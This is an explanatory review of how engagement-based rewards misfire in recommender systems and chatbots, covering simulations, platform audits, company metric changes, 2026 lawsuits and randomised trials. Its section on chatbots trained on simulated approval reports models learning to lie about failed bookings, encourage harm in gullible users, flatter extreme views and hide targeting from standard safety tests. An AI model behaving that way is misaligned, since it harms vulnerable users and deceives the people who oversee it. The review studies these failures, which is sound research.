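Suppose a feed turns a keen gardener into a fan of celebrity gossip. A gossip item might be worth 0.9 under her current tastes and 0.1 under her old ones, so it adds 0.8 to the penalty. An item worth the same under both adds nothing.

The researchers use two versions of the safe tastes, the user's original tastes and the "natural" tastes the user would have developed with a feed of random selections. They treat the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender. Subtracting a third of each penalty from engagement gives current, original and natural tastes equal weight in the reward. The table shows how much the chosen items were worth under each set of tastes, averaged over 1,000 runs.

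| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by 31%, but the items it led users to had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but cut the planning recommender's engagement by 30%, leaving it below even that of the short-sighted recommender. Few companies would accept Carroll and colleagues' description of this loss as slight.

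A real platform can't observe users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sessions, using only what users saw and what they picked. A planning recommender trained on this model with the penalty did almost as well as one trained on the original simulated users, scoring 15.5 across the three columns combined, against 16.1. But the model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised planning recommender trained on it, putting it at 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. Its estimates still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so they are good enough for choosing between the two, but not for deciding whether either is safe to release.

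The researchers acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a planning agent would act on its incentive to manipulate. The simulation wasn't designed to measure how strongly real users' tastes respond to a feed.

### Who chooses the baseline

The penalty depends on which tastes are chosen as safe. On a real platform, the company's engineers would presumably make that choice, and so decide which changes in their users count as suspicious.

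A user's original tastes are a reasonable baseline over a week but a poor one over five years. Comparing an eighteen-year-old's tastes with those she had at thirteen will penalise changes that come with growing up. The random-feed baseline allows for such changes, but random recommendations also shape tastes. If most of the catalogue is clickbait, the "natural" tastes are those of someone who has been reading mostly clickbait.

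Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that it may be impossible to tell from the rewards alone which changes are legitimate. Bob's rewards could equally be those of someone who hates their first run and enjoys every later one, and most people would want a fitness coach to get them through that first run. An agent that serves only a person's original tastes can also cause changes that the person regrets. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises value by his original tastes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

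The researchers compare eight possible objectives, including the two baselines above, and find a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so restrictive that they may prevent the agent from acting. Their most careful proposal permits a policy only if every version of the user would prefer it to having no system. In Bob's case, the only permitted policy is to leave him alone. The same rule could stop a tutor or a therapy app from acting, even though people use them because they want to change.

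A baseline is probably more useful as an alarm than as part of the reward, though the 2022 paper proposes both uses. An alarm only has to be accurate enough to show people where to look. Once the baseline is part of the reward, it becomes another proxy, and the agent will optimise for its flaws too.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot can learn to exploit its users' approval even in conversations of one or two turns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a rating, and repeated rounds of training made highly rated behaviour more likely. The researchers built four kinds of conversation:

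- In therapy-style talks, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to report a success, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure about a risky choice but gave higher ratings after making it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
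- In political questions, users approved of agreement. The chatbot learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy-style conversations, eventually to 2%. They described these users to the chatbot as gullible or overdependent on it, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as some other detail distinguished the two groups.

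Making susceptible users rarer doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that can identify them still earns more by treating them differently. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group what it approves of earns 100. The gain from targeting is small, but nothing in the reward penalises it. The average rating would also barely change, so a company watching only the average could easily miss the targeting.

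The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence.
- **Filtering with another model.** A second language model removed conversations that it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

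Standard tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (unwarranted agreement or flattery) often hardly changed. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. A general test rarely includes the kind of user for whom the chatbot behaves differently.

Williams and colleagues tried planning over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. This doesn't support the idea that long horizons are the main danger, but training was unstable at that length, so they suspect their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon.

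The 2% figure is an assumption. The experiment shows that the training method can find a minority this small, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. Evidence about real users has to come from deployed systems, such as the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Rewarding approval doesn't make every model worse in every respect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write social media posts about news articles. A simulated audience of 20 people chose between pairs of posts, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning posts and the audience's comments. The table compares each model before and after training.

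| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contests won against its untrained version | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before → after | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour, before → after | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, although more than 95% of the posts still contained none. Llama became both more popular and more accurate. The same kind of audience therefore rewarded changes that made Qwen less truthful and Llama more truthful, and it is hard to say why from only two models.

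El and Zou also checked one of their results with real people. In a separate sales task, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the model had evidently learned something from the simulated buyers about what people find persuasive. El and Zou didn't run the same check on the social media posts, where the results differed most between the models.

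### Comfort and compulsive use

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, 2026) models harm that builds up over time, unlike the harm in these chatbot experiments, which came from individual answers. The simulated user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to the accumulated harm. An agent trained on engagement learned to provide immediate relief but did not improve the underlying loneliness. The researchers compare this agent with one trained on long-term well-being and argue for the second kind of reward.

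The result depends on the simulation's rule that repeated comfort does harm. If a comforting chat instead gave someone the confidence to phone a friend, the same engagement reward might work well. The simulation therefore demonstrates well how a reward can leave out harm that develops slowly, but it provides little evidence about whether companion chatbots make people lonelier.

Another 2026 simulation tests a possible remedy. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, give each simulated user a habitual system, which repeats what has paid off before, and a planning system, which considers consequences. The user values each action as follows:

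value = β × (value by planning) + (1 − β) × (value by habit)

A low β therefore describes a user who acts mostly from habit. Opening the app leads to a brief session, which has a 50% chance of becoming a long one with unpleasant after-effects. The user can also choose healthy activities or do nothing.

The researchers' recommender consists of two bandits. One receives +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The other receives +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. The researchers compared it with a recommender in which both bandits optimised for engagement, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

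With the engagement-only recommender, users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly ended up using the app compulsively, while users for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Few users of any type settled into moderate use. The recommender was made of bandits, which don't plan long-term, but it still produced compulsive use.

The two opposing parts reduced compulsive use, but many users eventually stopped using the app. Slowing down the part that sought engagement made moderate use more stable, because the other part had time to adapt. The best version let both parts learn from every interaction. It substantially reduced compulsive use for every type of user and, according to Livella and colleagues, did not sacrifice engagement. It also worked when the number of content types increased from 4 to 16. Some compulsive use persisted under difficult conditions.

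The finding that a platform could reduce compulsive use and keep its engagement is encouraging, but this is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. The simulation includes a form of moderate use with few penalties, and the restraining part receives a clear signal when a session has gone on too long, which a real feed would have to infer from behaviour.

### A tutor for learners who never forget

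A tutoring agent can have an apparently sensible reward and still learn from a poor imitation of a student. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a tutor that chose at each step between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The tutor lost 1 point per step, gained 1 for a correct quiz answer, lost 0.2 for a wrong one and gained 500 when the simulated learner reached the top level of mastery in every concept. A correct quiz answer therefore offset the step penalty, while teaching and reviewing each lost the tutor a point.

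Hallmark tested two versions, one given a summary of the learner's progress and one given the level the learner had reached in each concept. The table compares them with a tutor that repeated teach, quiz and review in order. The last two columns show each tutor's share of quizzes and reviews multiplied by its average number of steps.

| Tutor | Steps to mastery | Share of quizzes | Quizzes per learner | Reviews per learner |
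|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, progress summary | 25.3 | 36.1% | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained, level in each concept | 26.1 | 38.6% | 10.1 | 7.7 |
| Fixed order | 37.3 | 33.3% | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The trained tutors brought learners to mastery about 30% faster. Hallmark argues that the tutors favoured quizzes because a correct answer earned an immediate reward, and that this preference conflicts with research on lasting learning. But the preference was only a few percentage points, and each learner took fewer quizzes than with the fixed order. Quizzes also make learners recall what they have studied, which is useful practice.

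The fall in reviews looks more serious. The trained tutors gave nearly 40% fewer reviews than the fixed-order tutor. The simulated learner never forgot anything, so the faster course was better for that learner. The 500-point bonus rewarded mastery, but in the simulation mastery meant reaching a level once, not still knowing the material a month later.

Adding a penalty for quizzes would therefore not address the underlying problem. Hallmark proposes a learner whose knowledge fades, a tutor that knows how long ago the learner last practised each concept, and rewards for knowledge that lasts. Reviews would then have a benefit that the tutor could discover. Trials with real students would still be needed to show whether the resulting lessons help people.

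### How closely simulated users resemble people

Language models can now simulate users in much more detail than a direction on a circle or a four-level scale of mastery. Two studies have compared these simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

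*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people across 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar to one another and rarely frustrated or unclear, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave consistently more positive feedback than people did.

When feedback is the reward, a simulated user who praises everything gives an agent little reason to improve, and one who never gets annoyed can't teach it which habits drive people away. Simulators could therefore fail to penalise harmful behaviour that real users' complaints would have prevented. Williams and colleagues introduced another difference from real people by deliberately writing instructions that made some simulated users easy to exploit. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, so researchers can't simply adjust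 the rate of bad behaviour in a simulation up or down to get a rate for the public.

More capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people, so researchers can't count on better models to make simulated users behave like real ones. They could instead measure how often real users approve of misleading or harmful answers, and set their simulated users to approve at the same rate.

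## Audits, surveys and company records of working feeds

Researchers can also study live feeds directly. An audit records what a feed shows real users and compares it with what another rule would have shown them. Surveys ask users whether they wanted what they were shown. Company announcements, leaked files and court testimony reveal what a firm chose to reward and why it later changed the reward. Unlike simulations, these methods do not require researchers to assume how many users are vulnerable. However, they provide weaker evidence about causes, because a working feed usually differs from its alternatives in more than its reward.

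### An audit of Twitter's ranked timeline

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline and covered the page so that they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed.

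Participants then saw all of these tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. For every tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether it expressed hostility towards the side they opposed, and how it made them feel about each side.

The chronological list controls for people's choice of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see anger in both lists, so only the difference between the lists can come from the ranking. The table gives that difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings of chronological tweets varied. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would put the average ranked tweet above about 68% of chronological ones, and 0.06 SD would put it above about 52%.

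| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Animosity towards the reader's political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
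| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had predicted that ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, because they expected a platform that tests its algorithm for retention to favour pleasant feelings. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, the other three emotions in the survey. The ranked timeline was more emotionally intense, but not necessarily more unpleasant. Separate labels from the language model GPT-4 broadly matched the readers' judgements of the tweets' content.

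The last two rows are the most relevant to the reward. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But users rated the ranked timeline only slightly better than the chronological one overall, and worse for political tweets. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall and a misleading one in politics, where replies are perhaps more likely to be arguments.

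The audit probably makes the ranking look better than it was. Writers learn what the algorithm promotes, and users tend to follow accounts it has shown them, so engagement-based ranking has already influenced the chronological list. An audit at one moment can't detect this influence. The results are also harder to generalise because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past most of them. Their feelings about the other side may also have faded within the hour. A large experiment that changed Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months.

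### A feed ordered by stated preference

If ranking by engagement works badly, an obvious remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the survey answers they already had. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see them. They then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

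This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the ranked timeline, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds. This feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

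A conservative reader, for example, would see fewer liberals and fewer insults to conservatives, but about as many insults to liberals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how user value is defined. It gives users more of what they ask for, but it might disappoint a user who wanted calmer politics.

A full-scale version might behave differently from the simulation, which could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. Someone who rejected every tweet from the other side may have done so because all of those tweets were rude. Twitter could have searched a far larger pool for polite ones.

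With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so the tie-break rule determines much of the feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted towards the reader's own side. Users had rated these tweets just as highly as the ones they replaced, so in this case a designer could reduce hostility without overriding anyone's stated preferences.

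### The opposite pattern on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found that stated preferences pointed the other way for race and religion. Their argument starts from the difference between quick and considered choices. People are more prejudiced when they act fast, so an algorithm that learns from fast behaviour will treat some of that prejudice as a preference. In their model, a user engages with a post with probability:

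logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Here u is the post's real value to the user, and g is 1 if someone from another social group wrote the post and 0 otherwise. The bias b is larger when people choose quickly.

If b is 0.3, a user who values an own-group post and an out-group post equally, at u = 1, engages with the first 73% of the time and the second 67% of the time. A ranker that predicts engagement will therefore put the own-group post first. The out-group post would need a value of about 1.43 to rank equally. If people chose more slowly and b were 0.1, a value of 1.11 would be enough.

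Prediction can make this worse. A ranker uses similar past posts to estimate a new post's chances of engagement, so it may demote an out-group post that no user would have treated unfairly. It also pools data across people, which lets some users' prejudice affect other users' feeds. Because people read from the top, they are less likely to see the demoted posts.

Agan and colleagues first tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants chose films that strangers had recommended, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers' names to suggest that they belonged to the participant's own group or to another. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

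The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns largely from scrolling, which users described as fairly automatic. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom users said they chose with more thought. The researchers asked American users how much they wanted to see each friend's post and compared the answers with the News Feed ranking. Posts that people wanted more tended to rank higher, so the engagement signal carried information about preference. But among posts that users said they wanted equally, those by friends of another race ranked lower. Posts by same-race friends in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by other-race friends in the quarter above.

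The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know. They found the same contrast between the two algorithms in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

Participants may have overstated their interest in friends of another race to look good. Agan and colleagues argue against this explanation because participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and the same motive should have distorted their answers about potential friends too. Their argument is reasonable, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that quick behaviour alone caused the bias. The laboratory result is better evidence for the mechanism, while the audit is better evidence of how large the bias is on a real service.

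Ranking by stated preference would have raised out-group posts in the Facebook audit, but it removed them in the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is more deliberate than racial bias, so it persists when people reflect. The material may also explain the difference, since Facebook users were judging posts by people they had chosen as friends, while many of the political tweets contained insults. Under either explanation, a designer can't assume that asking people what they prefer will make a feed more open to other groups.

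### Regret, and platforms that users would rather nobody had

People can want to see most of the posts in a feed and still regret the hour they spent on it. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho and colleagues (2021) logged which features 29 Android users opened in Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk over a week, asked them during that week whether they regretted the use, and interviewed them afterwards. Short recommended videos drew people into watching a little more, and suggested posts next to the search box distracted them from what they had come to do. These patterns fit an engagement reward that favours content which leaves people wanting more.

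But people also regretted checking posts and stories from accounts they followed. They opened the app out of habit, quickly ran out of anything new and found the visit pointless. A better ranking reward would do little to prevent this. The study had only 29 participants, so it is more useful for showing how regret arises than for measuring how common it is.

A larger poll suggests that regret differs greatly between services. In 2024, Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and prominent critic of teenage smartphone use, and Will Johnson of the Harris Poll surveyed 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27. Half wished that X had never been invented, compared with 47% for TikTok, 37% for Facebook, 34% for Instagram and 15% for YouTube. All five services use algorithms that learn from behaviour to choose posts or videos, so using such an algorithm can't by itself explain the differences. YouTube's library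 of tutorials and music may matter more, or its ranking may be better, but the poll doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The answers also may not reflect personal regret, since someone can dislike what X has done to politics without regretting their own use of it.

People who wish a platform didn't exist may keep using it because everyone else does, rather than because they have weak self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how much the students valued having everyone at their university deactivate, themselves included. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid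 and asked to do.

| Average value over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

Economists usually take figures like the one in the first row as a product's value to its users, and by that measure both platforms do a lot of good. The figures in the second row have the opposite sign. The average TikTok user would be $59 worse off as the only one to leave, but $28 better off if nobody were on the platform. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025 also finds positive welfare by the standard measure and negative welfare once the effect on non-users is included.

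In the two-selves model, the option to quit protects users, but this trap weakens that protection. Quitting now means missing what friends are talking about, so users may keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off than if it didn't exist. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this, because each user could truthfully say they were glad they opened the app that evening when the alternative was being left out.

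The dollar figures are averages for students, whose social lives may depend unusually heavily on two apps. The figures also measure the value of the whole platform rather than of its ranking. A chronological Instagram could create the same trap if everyone used it, so the study is evidence that use can overstate welfare, but not that an engagement reward is the cause.

### YouTube: from views to watch time to surveys

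Company records can show what a firm rewarded and why it stopped. Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's search and recommendation engineering, described YouTube's changes in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018) and in a company post, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube at first relied on clicks and views, which mostly showed that a title and thumbnail had attracted someone. In 2012 it began using watch time in its recommendations. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change.

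A 20% fall in the old measure suggests how much of it had come from videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. The new measure had a weakness of its own, so the fall doesn't show that viewers were better off. In Doerr's book, Goodrow recalls asking colleagues to imagine someone searching for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches the knot in a minute, and another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes and may leave the viewer unable to tie it. Colleagues from Google's search team chose the short one. Goodrow wanted to rank the long one first, arguing that people who watch for longer are happier.

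This example matches the padded course in the two-selves model. The long video, with its jokes, was probably better for a viewer who wanted entertainment, but not for one with a wedding in twenty minutes. It scores higher on watch time in both cases. YouTube nevertheless set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, which it uses to measure what Goodrow's 2021 post calls valued watch time. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars. Ten minutes spent on a video that fails to teach a knot would not count if the disappointed viewer gave it a low rating. YouTube also trains a model to predict the ratings of viewers who don't answer.

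The sequence is good evidence that YouTube twice judged its proxy inadequate, and that it would accept a large fall in one measure to improve another. It is weaker evidence that users became more satisfied, because the account comes from an executive defending the system, and the post doesn't compare satisfaction before and after the surveys entered the ranking. YouTube also continued to reward watch time, so a video that pleases someone for an hour still counts for more than one that pleases them for a minute.

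### Facebook: points for "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the company's best-known change to News Feed, which would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. He expected time on the service and some kinds of engagement to fall, but said the remaining time would be more valuable.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, drew on internal documents that gave a further motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The documents also gave the points that the new formula assigned to each interaction, before adjustments for how closely the people knew each other:

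| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Suppose a holiday photo is likely to draw 100 likes and 2 long comments, for 160 points, while a post about a parking dispute is likely to draw 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments, for 370. The formula promotes the dispute because a long hostile reply earns as many points as a long friendly one. Facebook wanted to encourage conversation between people who cared about each other, but it rewarded the amount of conversation.

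According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and European political parties told the company that the ranking change had pushed them towards more negative messages. In 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this fix if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the same proxy metric whose flaws it was meant to correct.

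Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*. It cut the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active.

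In the parking example, removing the angry reactions would take only 50 points off the dispute's 370 and leave it well ahead of the photo. The real change evidently had a larger effect, perhaps because angry reactions helped the ranker identify the worst posts. If the internal finding is right, the old weight had been harming users without benefiting the firm, which is misspecification even from Facebook's standpoint. Outsiders can't check the analysis, and a former employee, Frances Haugen, chose which documents to copy. But staff wrote them for colleagues, so they had less reason to flatter the company than they would have had in a public announcement.

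### The 2026 trials

American courts have since heard claims that the design of these services harms children. The first important verdicts came in March 2026. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The next day, according to Common Dreams' *Earthquake for Big Tech* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child.

The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict because Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October and Snap, the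 remaining defendant, also settled on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

A New Mexico jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the mental health harms its apps caused. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported that a judge added $567 million on 6 August. The money is for a teenage mental health fund, and the judge also ordered changes to how the platforms work. A separate New Mexico case led to a $25 billion order in October. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) explains that this case concerned Meta misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. It therefore has little bearing on whether the feed is compulsive.

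The August trial, in a federal court in Oakland, lasted just over a week. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try their claims, with a jury advising the judge, who would make the final ruling (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended its record on child safety. Meta settled with the states for $17 billion before Zuckerberg could testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the deal the same day, 26 August (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

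### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Many psychologists object to the term "addiction", which is central to these cases. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for social media, and the main American psychiatric manual doesn't recognise social media addiction as a diagnosis either. Frequent use can also be a habit, which people repeat with little thought but can change without the craving or withdrawal that addiction implies.

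Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 adult Instagram users in the United States. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a further experiment, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. If that holds more widely, lawsuits and headlines about addiction could themselves do some harm.

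The objection is strong against claims that a large share of users are clinically addicted, but weaker against the lawsuits, because the survey covered adults and the plaintiffs' claims concern children. Two per cent of the 380 respondents is only about eight people, too few for a precise estimate. Official manuals also change slowly. The World Health Organization adopted gaming disorder only in 2019, long after people had begun to seek help for it.

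In the two-selves model, an engagement reward can be misspecified even if nobody is addicted, because people need only watch a few more videos than they would choose on reflection. A few people may also use a service compulsively even though its reward serves most users well.

### What a verdict can show about a reward

A civil jury decides whether a plaintiff's claims are more likely true than not. The Los Angeles jury considered one woman's history with two companies' products. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree on a civil verdict, so this verdict is evidence that at least nine people who heard both sides thought the products had harmed her. It doesn't show how often other users are harmed or whether the average user benefits.

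The Oakland case does not isolate the effect of the reward. *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendation. A team could replace the recommender's reward with a perfect measure of user value without changing the other three. Showing that the reward caused the harm would require comparing similar users on the same service under different rewards. The New Mexico verdict is even less relevant to this question, because it rested partly on what Meta had concealed. Settlements establish no facts about harm.

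Testimony and internal documents are better evidence about the reward than the verdicts are. If Béjar's account is accurate, Meta pursued frequent and lengthy use knowing the harm it did, which is a conflict of interest rather than a mistaken proxy. A firm in that position has little reason to change its reward unless the penalty is large. The settlement is worth up to $17 billion over ten years, or at most $1.7 billion a year on average, compared with Meta's revenue of $201 billion in 2025.

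The settlement's terms may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from under-18s and accept an independent auditor. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour.

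None of the listed terms changes what Meta's personalised feed rewards. The two-hour daily limit caps how much engagement the feed can get from a teenager, but within that time the ranker can still favour whatever holds attention. Only one term, an option for under-18s to have a feed that isn't personalised, removes the reward altogether.

Some users may not like a chronological feed. Larry Magid, a safety advocate who advises Meta, told Sataua about switching a Facebook feed to chronological order, finding it boring and going back to the algorithm. In the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological feed, but this was not true of political tweets.

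## Randomised experiments on media platforms

Random assignment comes closer to isolating the effect of a feed's reward than an audit or a jury, neither of which can separate it from the effects of other differences between feeds. If researchers randomly choose who gets a changed feed, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and even traits nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the change.

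Most of these trials test how a different feed affects one person, and changing the reward for a whole platform may have different effects. A trial usually changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people, whose friends keep their old feeds and go on sharing the same posts. Creators still write for the ranking that everyone else sees. Researchers who work without a platform's help often use a browser extension, a small program that rearranges a page before the user sees it, but these extensions don't work in the phone apps where most people use social media. The platform's own ranker also keeps its old reward and goes on learning from what people click.

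### Time limits that people chose for themselves

In the two-selves model, people stay on an app for longer than they would choose on reflection. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured this extra time in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an Android program that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomised participants twice, once to decide who received a cash bonus and once to decide who received a tool that set time limits.

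The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. People offered the bonus used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had made it easier to keep using them less, an effect economists call habit formation.

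The limit tool let people set a daily maximum for each app. The phone blocked the app once they reached it, and in most cases they couldn't lift the block straight away. Although nobody was paid to use the tool, 78% of those who had it set limits tight enough to bind and kept them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. A person with perfect self-control has no reason to pay to restrict their own phone use, so this is unusually good evidence of a reflective preference that behaviour doesn't reveal. The tool is also hardly paternalistic, because users chose their own limits.

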